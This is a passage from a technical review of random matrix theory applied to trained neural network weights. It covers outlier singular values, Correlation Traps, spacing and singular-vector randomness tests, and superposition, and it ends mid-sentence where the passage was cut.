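Matrices that write to the residual stream have one row for each of its coordinates, and matrices that read from it have one column for each. If a matrix writes unusually strongly to coordinate 2533, its row 2533 has a large norm. If that norm is large enough, the matrix has an outlier singular value whose left singular vector lies mostly on that coordinate. Similarly, a matrix that reads unusually strongly from the coordinate has a large column norm, which can produce an outlier whose right singular vector lies mostly on it. The early down-projection matrix that creates the massive activations has individual weights far larger than the rest, so both singular vectors of its outlier can be concentrated on a few coordinates.

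An extreme activation can occur without an extreme weight. After normalization, a single coordinate of a 4096-dimensional vector can be as large as 64, while a typical one is about 1. If a coordinate is that large, a key matrix with an ordinary column for it would still produce a very large key.

Chavan and colleagues calculated how much of the largest activation in a feedforward layer of the image encoders came from the top three singular components of the weight matrix. In layer 5, the share was 14% for CLIP, 89% for SigLIP and 95% for SigLIP2. In layer 1, it was below 10% for all three. A large singular value is not sufficient for a large share, because the input also has to point along the corresponding right singular vector. SigLIP's top singular value was 7.59 in layer 9, where the share was only 14%, and 4.86 in layer 5, where the share was 89%. Chavan and colleagues don't compare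 the singular values with a noise edge, so their results don't show which of them are outliers.

The learned factors in normalization layers make the columns of a stored matrix harder to interpret. If we halve a layer's factor for one coordinate and double the corresponding column of every matrix that takes the layer's output as input, the network behaves the same, but the spectra of the stored matrices change. Qiu and colleagues found a factor of 0.004 at the residual sink of one model, where most factors were close to 1. Once multiplied by that factor, a stored column with five times the usual norm would have only 2% of the usual norm. In LLaMA-13B, however, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the factors increase the number of channels with outlying values. It is therefore better to multiply each column by its factor before computing the spectrum,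 as Sun and colleagues do.

Dewage and colleagues looked for recurring coordinates in the attention matrices of their eleven transformers. They computed the norm of each row or column that corresponds to a residual-stream coordinate, and flagged the coordinate if its norm was more than four standard deviations above the matrix's average. For six of the transformers, a table lists some of the most persistent coordinates and the number of layers in which they flagged each one.

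| Model | Coordinate | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 381 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 layers) | 2533 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3431 | 25 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1512 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| LLaMA-3-8B (32 layers) | 4055 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2977 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 373 | 16 | 23 | 0 | 9 |

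Chance does not explain these flags. If the norms followed a bell curve, a matrix with 4096 coordinates would have about 0.13 flags on average, and the flags would fall on different coordinates in different layers. Several of the coordinates were already known. Coordinates 308 and 381 are the outlier dimensions that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT-base, and 2533 is one of the two massive coordinates of LLaMA-2-7B.

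Dewage and colleagues suggest that the recurring coordinates are privileged communication channels, and that 1512, which they flag in every layer's output matrix, is a dedicated channel for writing. This may be right, but a large norm shows only that a matrix reads or writes strongly at a coordinate. The coordinate may not carry information about the text, since the most extreme values at coordinate 2533, for example, are practically constant. A flagged coordinate also may not produce an outlier in the spectrum. If norms vary as little as they do in white noise, a norm four standard deviations above the mean exceeds it by about 4%, but a square matrix needs an excess of 41% to produce an outlier.

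Their counts of individual large weights seem less reliable. The table of weights beyond 4σ seems to repeat the counts of outlying singular values by mistake. It lists 48,599 weights for the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, or 1,518.7 per layer, which is exactly the average number of singular values they flag per layer. It lists 49,133 for the query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, but their removal experiment zeroed 883,337 weights beyond 4σ, about 26 times as many as Gaussian noise would produce.

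The removal experiment suggests that the large weights matter. Zeroing 234,239 of them in the key matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, less than 0.2% of the entries, lowered its MMLU score from 66.0% to 44.2%. The experiment did not include removing an equal number of ordinary weights for comparison, although it would be surprising if that did as much damage.

GPT-2's embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, has a cleaner spectrum than most. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, subtracted the mean of each column and found a smooth bulk with roughly 10 to 30 outliers above it. Subtracting the means removes the average embedding, which could produce an outlier by itself. The matrix has so many more rows than columns that white noise would occupy only the range from 0.88 to 1.12, and components with a strength of just 0.35 would be visible.

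Seddik fitted the bulk with a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law that, unlike a white-noise model, allows different variances in different directions. Seddik estimated those variances from the embedding matrix itself, so the baseline already includes some of the matrix's structure, and a close fit is less impressive. Seddik presents the outliers as the low-rank signal in the embeddings, but doesn't identify what any of them represents. Some could come from rogue dimensions or from groups of tokens with unusually large embeddings.

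### Outliers that survive shuffling

In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin use the outliers that remain after shuffling, which they call Correlation Traps, to detect overfitting.

They continued training three networks long after grokking, until test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They call this late decline "anti-grokking". One network was a small transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number. Its average test accuracy was 40% before grokking, 97% after it and 68% during anti-grokking. None of its eight matrices had traps in the first two phases, and each had between 3 and 7 in the last.

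The other two experiments followed the same pattern. In one, a network that learned to classify handwritten digits from only 1,000 images had no traps after 100,000 or a million steps, but an average of 7.5 in its first layer after ten million. In the other, a GPT-2-style model learned to combine facts from an artificial database, and its traps appeared at about the time its test loss was lowest. The timing of the traps is the best evidence for the method, because the traps distinguish two phases that both have high training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

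Weight decay reduced the traps in the first layer of the digit classifier from 7.5 to 2, and test accuracy fell much less than without it. The second layer had one trap in both cases. Prakash and Martin take this as support for the link between traps and overfitting. But weight decay also limits extreme values where overfitting is not the issue, as in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, so the reduction in traps and the smaller drop in accuracy could be separate effects of weight decay. Prakash and Martin checked that changing the overall scale of the weights doesn't create traps, but this doesn't test the effect of a few extreme weights.

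The ordinary causes of outliers behave differently under shuffling:

- A nonzero mean survives completely, because moving the entries around doesn't change their average. It can account for at most one outlier per matrix.
- A sufficiently large single weight survives.
- A loud row or column disappears if its norm comes from many moderately large weights, because shuffling scatters them. If it comes from one or two enormous weights, those can still produce outliers.
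- A learned direction spread over the whole matrix disappears.

Despite the name, then, a Correlation Trap is not a correlation between weights. It reflects their average or their largest values.

Several large weights can also produce a trap together, which Prakash and Martin say is the usual case. This happens more easily in small matrices. In the 200×200 second layer of the digit classifier, a single weight of about 14σ is enough to produce an outlier. Suppose the layer has 20 weights of 13σ, each slightly too small to produce an outlier alone. After shuffling, about two pairs will typically share a row or column, and each pair forms a component of 18σ, which is enough to produce an outlier just beyond the edge. In a 4096×4096 matrix, 20 large weights would very rarely share a row or column. The number of traps should vary from one shuffle to the next, and Prakash and Martin report that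 it does.

The single trap in the second layer could simply come from a nonzero mean in the weights, since a mean of only σ/14 would be enough to produce it. Large weights are the likelier cause, because all three layers had some extreme weights by then, but subtracting the mean before shuffling would show which explanation is right.

Prakash and Martin accept that some traps are harmless, and propose a test that needs no training or test data:

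1. Replace the trap's direction with a random vector.
2. Feed random inputs to the original network and the altered one.
3. Measure the difference between their output probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Within each network, larger divergences were associated with larger changes in test error. However, they class a trap as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, and replacing most traps either reduced accuracy or had little effect. If replacing a trap reduces accuracy, the trap is useful to the network, at least in its current state, so the test measures how much a trap influences the output but not whether that influence is bad.

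The evidence of harm is stronger for the digit classifier. During the late decline, it classified too many images as "5", and replacing a trap direction in the first layer with random numbers substantially reduced this bias. The unaltered network also classified almost all random inputs, which contained no digits, as "5".

Prakash and Martin then screened GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and found many traps. They suggest that large models may be overfitting their training data, but describe the result as screening evidence that doesn't establish harm. I give it little weight as evidence of overfitting, because large language models can develop enormous weights for other reasons, as LLaMA-2-7B does in its down-projection matrices. GPT-OSS has no massive activations, so that mechanism may not apply, but it does have residual sinks. A more informative test would track the traps throughout the training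 of a large model whose accuracy on new data is known at each stage.

### Checking an outlier step by step

Suppose a 4096×4096 matrix has a mean of σ/10, one row with three times the usual standard deviation, one weight of 128σ, and a learned component of strength 3 spread over all the weights. Its spectrum has outliers at about 6.6, 3.2, 2.5 and 3.3, respectively. Only the one at 3.3 is a direction shared by the whole layer, but you can't tell that from the values alone. The checks below distinguish them. If the matrix takes its input from a normalization layer, the checks apply after its columns have been multiplied by that layer's learned factors.

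1. **Subtract the mean.** This removes the outlier at 6.6. Real matrices may also need the mean of each row or column subtracted, because an overall average of zero can hide offsets that cancel.
2. **Equalize the row and column norms.** The outlier at 3.2 disappears, and the weight of 128σ shrinks too, because it inflates the norms of its own row and column. Keep the original matrix and a list of the rows and columns that changed most, since they may be massive coordinates or important neurons.
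3. **Measure concentration.** Look at the singular vectors of each outlier before and after equalizing. In the original matrix, the largest coordinate holds about 75% of the squared length of both vectors for the outlier at 2.5, and about 88% of the left one for the outlier at 3.2. The inverse participation ratio summarizes concentration over all the coordinates in a single number.
4. **Shuffle the original matrix, then the centred one.** In the original, the outliers at 6.6 and 2.5 survive. In the centred matrix, only the one at 2.5 does, which identifies it as the work of large weights.
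5. **Ask what remains.** The outlier at 3.3 survives the first two steps, has spread-out singular vectors and disappears under shuffling. It is a reasonable candidate for a learned direction, but only the inputs that activate it and the effect of removing it can show what it does.

The discarded outliers may matter just as much to the network. LLaMA-2-7B fails without its massive activations, even though they act as constants.

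## Testing whether the bulk is random

In most trained matrices, the bulk contains most of the singular values, and the rest are outliers. A good Marchenko–Pastur fit shows only that each range contains about the share of singular values expected of a random matrix. Random matrix theory also predicts the gaps between neighbouring singular values, how much the number of singular values varies from one interval to another, and the components of the singular vectors. Thamm and colleagues tested all three predictions on image networks, and the results are their main evidence that trained weights are mostly random.

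### Gaps between neighbouring singular values

In a 4096×4096 noise matrix, neighbouring singular values are about 0.00044 apart near 1 but 0.0012 apart near 1.9, because the bulk thins out toward its edge. Unfolding removes this difference, so that all the gaps can go into one histogram. It replaces each singular value s_i with

ξ_i = m × (share of the smoothed spectrum below s_i)

After this step, the average gap is 1 everywhere in the spectrum. For a random matrix, the unfolded gaps g closely follow the Wigner surmise:

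P(g) = (πg/2)·exp(−πg²/4)

If the singular values were scattered independently, the gaps would follow exp(−g) instead. The two laws differ most clearly for small gaps. Under the Wigner surmise, 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for independent values.

A symmetric 2×2 matrix shows why small gaps are rare. If its diagonal entries are a and c and its off-diagonal entry is b, its eigenvalues differ by √[(a−c)² + 4b²]. This gap is small only if a−c and b are both near zero. With suitable Gaussian entries, a−c and 2b are independent and have equal variance. The gap is then the length of a random vector in a plane, and its distribution is exactly the surmise. Physicists call this scarcity of small gaps level repulsion. It also occurs in large matrices, and in the singular values of W, because their squares are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀW.

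The Brody distribution covers the cases in between:

P(g) = B(1+β)·g^β·exp(−B·g^(1+β))

B keeps the average gap at 1. Independent values give β = 0, and the Wigner surmise is the case β = 1.

Thamm and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the gaps in 22 layers with the surmise. This test finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the surmise is right. The layers come from six networks. MLP512 and MLP1024 are fully connected, miniAlexNet is a small convolutional network, and the other three are large published image classifiers.

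| Network | Layers | p-values | Brody β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP512, three training runs | 9 | 0.35–0.99 | 0.79–1.04 |
| MLP1024 | 3 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.91–1.03 |
| miniAlexNet | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 0.16–0.67 | 0.83–0.96 |
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.31–0.92 | 0.92–0.99 |
| VGG19 | 3 | 0.38–0.65 | 0.92–0.97 |

None of the 22 layers fails the test at the usual 5% level. A check on the convolutional layers shows that the method can produce a different answer. These layers store their weights in a four-dimensional array, which Thamm and colleagues flatten into a matrix. When they built such an array from random diagonal matrices, whose singular values are independent, the flattened matrix still showed the gap distribution of independent values.

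The 22 p-values average 0.62 and all exceed 0.16, which is higher than expected even if the hypothesis is true. In independent tests of a true hypothesis, p-values should average 0.5, and the chance that all 22 exceed 0.16 is about 2%. They are probably too high because the test treats the gaps as independent draws. In a random matrix, a large gap tends to have smaller neighbours, and unfolding fixes the average gap at 1. Both effects bring the observed distribution closer to the prediction than it would be with independent draws, so the test rejects too rarely.

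A high p-value also means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and the test can miss a large one. Suppose some of the gaps come from independent values and the rest follow the surmise. In a layer with 512 singular values, about a quarter of the gaps would have to come from independent values for the test to have a 50% chance of detecting them. With 4096 singular values, the share is about 9%, or some 370 gaps. A few dozen learned components in the bulk would therefore be very hard to detect this way.

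The gaps depend little on the rest of the spectrum. For example, Martin and Mahoney found no acceptable Marchenko–Pastur fit for AlexNet's second fully connected layer, but its gaps still pass the test with a p-value of 0.23.

### Counting over wider intervals

Neighbouring gaps show only the finest scale of the spectrum. The number variance extends the test to longer stretches. After unfolding, an interval of length L should contain L singular values on average, and the number variance Σ²(L) is the average squared deviation from that number. For independent values it equals L. For a random matrix it grows only logarithmically:

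Σ²(L) ≈ (2/π²)·[ln(2πL) + γ + 1 − π²/8]

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. An interval with 10 expected values has a number variance of 0.91 in a random matrix, so the count is usually between 9 and 11. With independent values the variance is 10, and counts of 7 or 13 are common. For 100 expected values, the two variances are 1.4 and 100.

Thamm and colleagues found logarithmic growth in all the trained layers they plotted, with only small differences from the initial weights. This is a harder test to pass than the one for the gaps, because repulsion between immediate neighbours is not enough to produce logarithmic growth.

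The test still cannot detect irregularities that span many singular values, because unfolding relies on a smoothed version of the observed spectrum. The smoothing here averages over about 15 neighbouring singular values. Any much wider irregularity becomes part of the smooth curve, so unfolding removes it. Thamm and colleagues therefore leave out intervals much longer than the smoothing window. Both tests would miss a learned feature that changes the density over hundreds of singular values.

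### Testing the singular vectors

The components of a random singular vector with m entries are close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. Researchers who study weight matrices call this the Porter–Thomas distribution. The name comes from nuclear physics, where it refers to the distribution of the squared components. *From pink to brown* (2026) uses the squared version for quantum states. Both versions assume that the vector is random.

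The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a correction here, because a singular vector has length exactly 1. If some components are large, the others must be smaller, so the components are not quite independent and the standard tables give the wrong p-values. Staats and colleagues (2022) work out the right ones by simulation:

1. Draw 50,000 random Gaussian vectors and scale each to length 1.
2. Measure the largest difference between each vector's cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one.
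3. Measure the same difference for the singular vector.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated vectors with a larger difference.
5. Average the p-values of 15 neighbouring singular vectors to reduce the scatter.

For random vectors, the average p-value should be near 0.5. Staats and colleagues give its standard deviation as 0.05, but averaging 15 independent p-values would give 0.075, and 0.05 would fit a window of about 30. If the window is 15, the lower limit of the normal range (two standard deviations below the mean) is 0.35 instead of 0.40, which would move any boundary slightly upward.

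The inverse participation ratio is a second test of the same vectors:

IPR = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₘ⁴

The inverse participation ratio equals 1 if a single coordinate holds the whole vector and 1/m if all m coordinates are equally large. For a random vector it averages 3/(m+2), which follows from the participation ratio in *From pink to brown*. For m = 4096, this average is 0.00073, and the ratio varies by only about 2.5% between random vectors.

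The two tests detect different kinds of structure. If one coordinate of a 4096-dimensional vector holds 5% of the squared length, the IPR is more than four times the random value, but the other 4095 components still look Gaussian, so the vector would usually pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If instead a small offset common to all the components accounts for 0.3% of the squared length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value typically falls to around 0.05, while the IPR barely changes.

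In the fully connected image networks and in AlexNet and VGG19, Thamm and colleagues found that singular vectors with small and intermediate singular values looked random. The p-values fell only near the largest singular values, where the IPR rose. In a convolutional layer of miniAlexNet, the vectors deviated from randomness at both ends of the spectrum, but this result is less reliable because the layer has only 300 singular vectors.

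Staats and colleagues (2022) located the change more precisely in a layer of a fully connected network. In the weights' own units, the fitted bulk ended near 2, and the averaged p-values left the normal range at 2.3. The singular values above that point made up 14.3% of the total. The two estimates agree well, considering that one uses the singular values and the other uses the singular vectors. The gap between them is roughly what we would expect from the detection threshold, because the vector of an outlier just past the edge is still mostly noise.

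In the bulk, however, the p-values were often above the normal range. Staats and colleagues trace this to the top singular vectors, whose components have an average clearly different from zero. The other singular vectors must be perpendicular to these, which forces their averages unusually close to zero, and random vectors with an average of exactly zero have a mean p-value of 0.74. To confirm this explanation, they added ten components with a small common offset to a 1024×512 noise matrix, and the mean p-value of the singular vectors rose from about 0.5 to 0.71. A p-value of 0.7 in the bulk is therefore a side effect of structure elsewhere in the matrix, not extra evidence of randomness.

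This also makes the low p-values at the top harder to interpret. The hidden layers of these networks take non-negative inputs, which can give the weights a nonzero mean. This produces a nearly constant singular vector, to which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is especially sensitive. Some of the departures that these papers count as learned information could be due only to the nonzero mean. Repeating the test after subtracting each row's mean would show how many remain.

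### The same tests on transformers

The bulk and the singular vectors agree less closely in transformers. *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), an early version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, applied the vector test to BERT and Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over BERT's layers, the vectors with the largest singular values departed from randomness in five of six types of matrix. In the sixth type, the up-projection, the vectors with small singular values departed instead. In the key matrices, vectors at both ends of the spectrum departed.

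Attention-output matrices can have nearly random spectra but non-random singular vectors. Their spectra have few outliers and stay close to the Marchenko–Pastur shape, which Staats and colleagues take as a sign that the matrices remain close to their initial state. Yet in block 20 of the Llama model, the attention-output matrix's singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum clearly fail the test for randomness. Weight decay is another reason to doubt that the matrices stay close to their initial state, because it can erase nearly all of the initial matrix over a long training run.

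Fine-tuning BERT to answer yes-or-no questions left the spectra almost unchanged. The p-values for the singular vectors moved slightly, mainly for vectors with small and intermediate singular values. The vectors can therefore reflect changes that the singular values do not.

*Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch using another measure of randomness. It rewrites query and value matrices as chains of smaller tensors and computes the entanglement entropy at each link. This quantity from quantum physics is highest when the squared singular values at a link are nearly equal. Away from the middle of the chain, the entropy reached its maximum possible value, as it would for a random matrix. But the singular values themselves departed from the Marchenko–Pastur law in both the tail and the overall shape.

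Other recent work applies these statistics to attention patterns, which the model computes anew for each text. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) uses the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two adjacent gaps, which averages about 0.536 for random matrices and 0.386 for independent values. It reports that Llama-3-8B's attention behaves like a random matrix when the model answers correctly and more like independent values when it hallucinates. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) uses the IPR to measure how far the singular vectors of attention scores concentrate on a few tokens. A related measure of how unevenly the key vectors are spread stayed near 1.5 in 16 models, from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. These results describe how a model processes an input and don't establish whether its stored weights are random.

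### Rich, typical and lazy training

A better way to judge the tests is to apply them to networks known to have learned in different ways. Thamm and colleagues did this by multiplying the input to the final softmax function by a constant α and dividing the loss by α². If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to change the output, so training is lazy. If α is small, the weights must change a lot, which is called rich training.

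They measured laziness by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. The approximation is nearly as accurate as the original in a lazy network, but much less accurate in a rich one. With α = 1, which they call typical training, the network was about halfway between the two.

The table gives the results for the second hidden layer of MLP512, with the network's accuracy on new images.

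| | Rich (α = 0.5) | Typical (α = 1) | Lazy (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.7% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Spectrum | Many large singular values | Bulk plus some large ones | Almost unchanged Marchenko–Pastur |
| Neighbouring gaps | Random | Random | Random |
| Number variance | Random | Random | Random |
| Singular vectors | Depart at both ends | Depart at the top | Random |

Thamm and colleagues conclude that the spectrum and the vectors can be used to tell how a network was trained. This seems right for these networks, and the method takes less computation than the linear approximation. But the two tests based on spacing gave the same result in every column, and the number variance showed no trend as α changed. The results of these tests therefore have little to do with how much the layer learned.

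The lazy network is the harder case, because it passed every test even though restoring this layer's initial weights reduced its accuracy by about eight points. Thamm and colleagues deny that the information was stored in the random-looking part of the spectrum. They argue that one lazy layer carries little information, and that the change in its weights is too small to detect beneath the initial weights but shows structure once the initial weights are subtracted.

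The reply explains why the tests failed and gives a good remedy for anyone who has the initial weights, but it doesn't help someone who has only the trained matrix. That person can't distinguish information hidden beneath noise from information stored in noise-like components, and in both cases "random" would be the wrong description of what the layer does.

### How little noise the spacing tests need

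The spacing tests gave the same result for all three networks because level repulsion appears very easily. In 1962, Dyson studied a matrix whose entries each follow their own Brownian motion. Its eigenvalues then behave like particles on a line, a process known as Dyson Brownian motion. Each eigenvalue receives random kicks, and each pair repels with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them.

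Nearby eigenvalues push each other apart long before the overall spectrum changes much. *Universality of local spectral statistics of random matrices* (2011) states Dyson's conjecture that, for an N×N matrix, the overall shape of the spectrum settles in a time of order 1 and the local arrangement of eigenvalues in a time of order 1/N. In *Universality of Random Matrices and Local Relaxation Flow*, Erdős, Schlein and Yau (2009) proved that the local time shrinks as a power of N, but did not establish Dyson's rate. They used this result to show that gaps between eigenvalues in a broad class of symmetric random matrices follow the same law as in the Gaussian case.

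The starting matrix need not be random. *Boundaries of sine kernel universality for Gaussian perturbations of Hermitian matrices* (2017) studies how much Gaussian noise must be added to a fixed matrix before the universal local pattern appears. A little noise is enough where the fixed matrix's eigenvalues are dense, but more is needed where they are sparse or have large gaps between them.

As a rough calculation for weights, suppose a 4096×4096 matrix with no randomness has singular values between 0 and 2, so the average gap between them is about 0.0005. Adding noise with standard deviation ε to each entry shifts each singular value by uᵀNv, where N is the noise matrix and u and v are the corresponding singular vectors. This shift also has standard deviation ε, so noise with ε = 0.0005 is enough to move the singular values by about one gap. A pure-noise matrix whose singular values also extend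 to 2 has entries with standard deviation 1/64, or 0.0156. The added noise is about 3% as strong and contributes only 0.1% of the sum of squared singular values.

Noise three times stronger, at about 10% of the pure-noise level, should make the gaps follow the surmise almost perfectly, while structure would still account for about 99% of the sum of squares. The number variance needs more noise than the gaps because singular values must rearrange over longer stretches. This amount is probably enough for intervals of about 10.

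Training itself produces this noise. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, show that the updates of stochastic gradient descent can be treated as such a process, with the ratio of learning rate to batch size setting the strength of the noise. They found the Wigner surmise in a teacher–student model and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple network that learns the distribution of its training data.

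Almost any matrix trained on random batches can therefore be expected to pass a spacing test, whether it learned much or little. Heavy nuclei show even more plainly that a system can pass without being random. Their energy levels repel in the same way, although the laws of physics determine every one of them.

A failed spacing test would be more interesting, because independent singular values could mean that a matrix consists of separate blocks that do not interact, as in the diagonal matrices Thamm and colleagues used as a check.

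### Why the vector test depends on the coordinates

Small amounts of noise are less likely to make structured singular vectors look random. The noise mixes each vector mainly with its neighbours in the spectrum, so a group of vectors concentrated on a few coordinates stays concentrated. This probably explains why the vectors distinguished rich from lazy training when the gaps did not.

The vector test's weakness is that it compares components along particular axes. A random vector has Gaussian components along any set of axes, but a learned vector can have them too. A learned direction that combines small contributions from thousands of neurons will often have nearly Gaussian components, for the same reason that sums of many independent numbers are nearly Gaussian.

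For example, suppose a 4096×4096 noise matrix contains a spike of strength 3 whose left and right singular vectors have Gaussian-looking components. The spike produces an outlier far beyond the edge of the bulk, with singular vectors that closely match its own. Both vector tests would still pass, but the spike can be detected from the outlier. If its strength were 0.9, it could not be detected from either the spectrum or the vectors.

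Rotating the residual stream of a transformer makes the dependence on coordinates explicit:

1. Fold the learned factors of the normalization layers into the matrices that follow them, in a model whose normalization only divides by the vector's length.
2. Choose a random rotation of the residual stream.
3. Apply it to every matrix that writes to the stream, and its inverse to every matrix that reads from it.

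The rotation leaves the model's outputs and every singular value unchanged. But it points each singular vector on the side facing the residual stream in a random direction, and the vector's p-values average 0.5 even for the largest outlier. The same learned function can therefore fail the test before the rotation and pass it afterward.

The vector test therefore detects relations between the singular vectors and the network's coordinates, such as a common offset, a few extreme coordinates or a preference for certain neurons. Such relations are evidence of structure, because chance would rarely produce them. Their absence is weaker evidence of randomness, particularly in the residual stream, where the architecture gives the axes no special role. The axes matter more inside a feedforward layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

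The image networks trained on deliberately wrong labels are a direct counterexample. Staats and colleagues (2022) found that these networks stored memorized labels mainly in components with intermediate singular values, although the corresponding vectors looked random. The labels were random too, as when a student copies a random teacher, but the network needed those components to reproduce its training data, which could not be seen from a p-value near 0.5.

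A test can avoid the dependence on coordinates by comparing singular vectors with directions chosen in advance, such as those along which a layer's inputs vary most. In 4096 dimensions, a random vector has an average squared overlap of 1/4096 with any fixed direction, so a squared overlap of even 1% would stand out. But this comparison requires running the network on data, which the tests in this section were meant to avoid.

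## When many weak features look like noise

The networks trained on wrong labels stored what they had memorized in components whose singular vectors looked random. Superposition is one way a network could do this on a much larger scale. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is any property of the input that the network tracks, such as the language of a text.

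### Three features in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Red is the vector (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Any other colour is represented by the sum of these vectors, weighted by its amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow, which is full red plus full green, becomes (1/2, √3/2).

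To read a colour back, we take the dot product of its vector with each of the three directions and set negative results to zero. Pure red gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which become 1, 0 and 0. Yellow gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so we recover red and green, but at half strength. White contains all three colours in full, and its vector is (0, 0), the same as black's. The scheme therefore works only if at most two of the three colours are present. Larger versions have the same limitation, so superposition requires sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from any given input.

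If we make the three directions the rows of a 3×2 matrix, both of its singular values are √(3/2), or about 1.22. These values depend on how evenly the directions cover the plane, not on what the features represent. The spectrum of a large matrix also depends on how the directions are arranged.

### Features in random directions

Suppose each of the n rows of W is the direction of one feature, a unit vector in m dimensions chosen independently at random. A random unit vector is a Gaussian vector divided by its length. In many dimensions the Gaussian vector's length hardly varies, so W is nearly a Gaussian noise matrix with σ = 1/√m, and its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The components of each direction need not be independent. *Rigidity of superdense coding* (2020) states a version of the law that requires only independent copies of a random vector with no preferred direction.

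With 4096 features in 1024 dimensions, σ√n is 2 and the singular values run from 1 to 3. Divided by σ√n, they run from 0.5 to 1.5, which is exactly the bulk of a 4096×1024 noise matrix. The gaps between singular values and the singular vectors would also pass the tests for randomness, even though every row is a feature that a network can use.

We can check that the features are usable by switching on 10 of them, adding up their rows, and taking the dot product of the sum with each of the 4096 directions. The result is 1 for a feature that is on and 0 for one that is off, plus interference of about √(10/1024) = 0.10, because two random directions in 1024 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. A cutoff at 1/2 classifies all 4096 features correctly more than 999 times in 1000. With 20 features on, the interference grows to 0.14, and on average 0.7 of the features that are off exceed the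 cutoff.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian matrices. With high probability, a single matrix works for every set of active features up to a size of order √(m/ln n). In the example, √(m/ln n) is about 11, but the size limit also depends on a constant factor.

The directions are useful because earlier layers write along them and later layers read along them. An analyst cannot see this from W alone.

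Features of unequal length stretch the bulk of the spectrum. *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes* (2022) sets out the original Marchenko–Pastur problem as a sum over random directions with random lengths. If a network gives important features longer vectors, this affects the spectrum in the same way as rows with unequal noise.

An outlier appears when the features share a component. Suppose each of the 4096 directions has 1% of its squared length along one shared direction, always with the same sign. This shared component is a spike of strength 3.2 and produces an outlier at about 3.4, beyond the bulk's edge at 1.5. The other 99%, which distinguishes the features from one another, stays in the bulk.

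### Features packed evenly

Random directions overlap more than they have to. If we square the overlap of every feature with every feature, itself included, and add the results, the total equals the sum of s⁴ over the singular values s. The sum of s² is fixed at n because the rows are unit vectors. The total is therefore smallest when all the singular values are equal, with s² = n/m. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a tight frame, and the three colours are an example.

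For 4096 features in 1024 dimensions, every singular value of a tight frame is 2, or 1 in the usual units, so the spectrum is much narrower than that of noise. A search for outliers would find nothing, because all the values lie in the middle of the range expected from noise. Only a comparison of the whole spectrum with the fitted noise curve would show the mismatch. But equal singular values don't prove that the matrix has learned anything, because a random orthogonal matrix has them before training starts.

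Packing the features evenly lowers the average squared overlap between two different features by a fraction of about q, from 1/m for random directions to (n−m)/[m(n−1)] for a tight frame. The reduction is 25% in the example, but only 1% with 100 times as many features as dimensions. As the ratio of features to dimensions grows, even packing helps less and the noise bulk narrows, which makes the two spectra harder to distinguish. The ideal arrangement also makes all the pairwise overlaps equal, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that such an arrangement can hold at most about m²/2 vectors.

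Small networks do come close to tight frames. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 of them to compress 1,024 features into between 16 and 512 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They measure the share of a dimension that feature i occupies by

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / sum over j of (w_i·w_j)²

where w_i is the direction of feature i, not necessarily of length 1. D_i is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 2/3 for each of the three colours. The shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if they add up to exactly that number, the features split into groups, each of which forms a tight frame in a subspace of its own.

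One example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The singular values are 1.22 and 1.22 for the triangle and 1.41 for the coin.

In the trained networks, the shares added up to nearly the full number of dimensions. This is good evidence of order in the wider networks but not in the narrowest ones, because random directions of equal length would already give a total of m/(1+q), which is 67% of the maximum for 512 dimensions and 98.5% for 16. Ivanov and colleagues also found that very sparse features were less confined to single groups. The features of language models are probably very sparse, so their arrangement may be closer to random than to a tight frame. Ivanov and colleagues checked the full use of dimensions only in these toy networks.

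### Many associations in one matrix

A weight matrix also has to turn inputs into outputs. Suppose W stores K associations, each of which maps a random input direction v to a random output direction u with strength θ:

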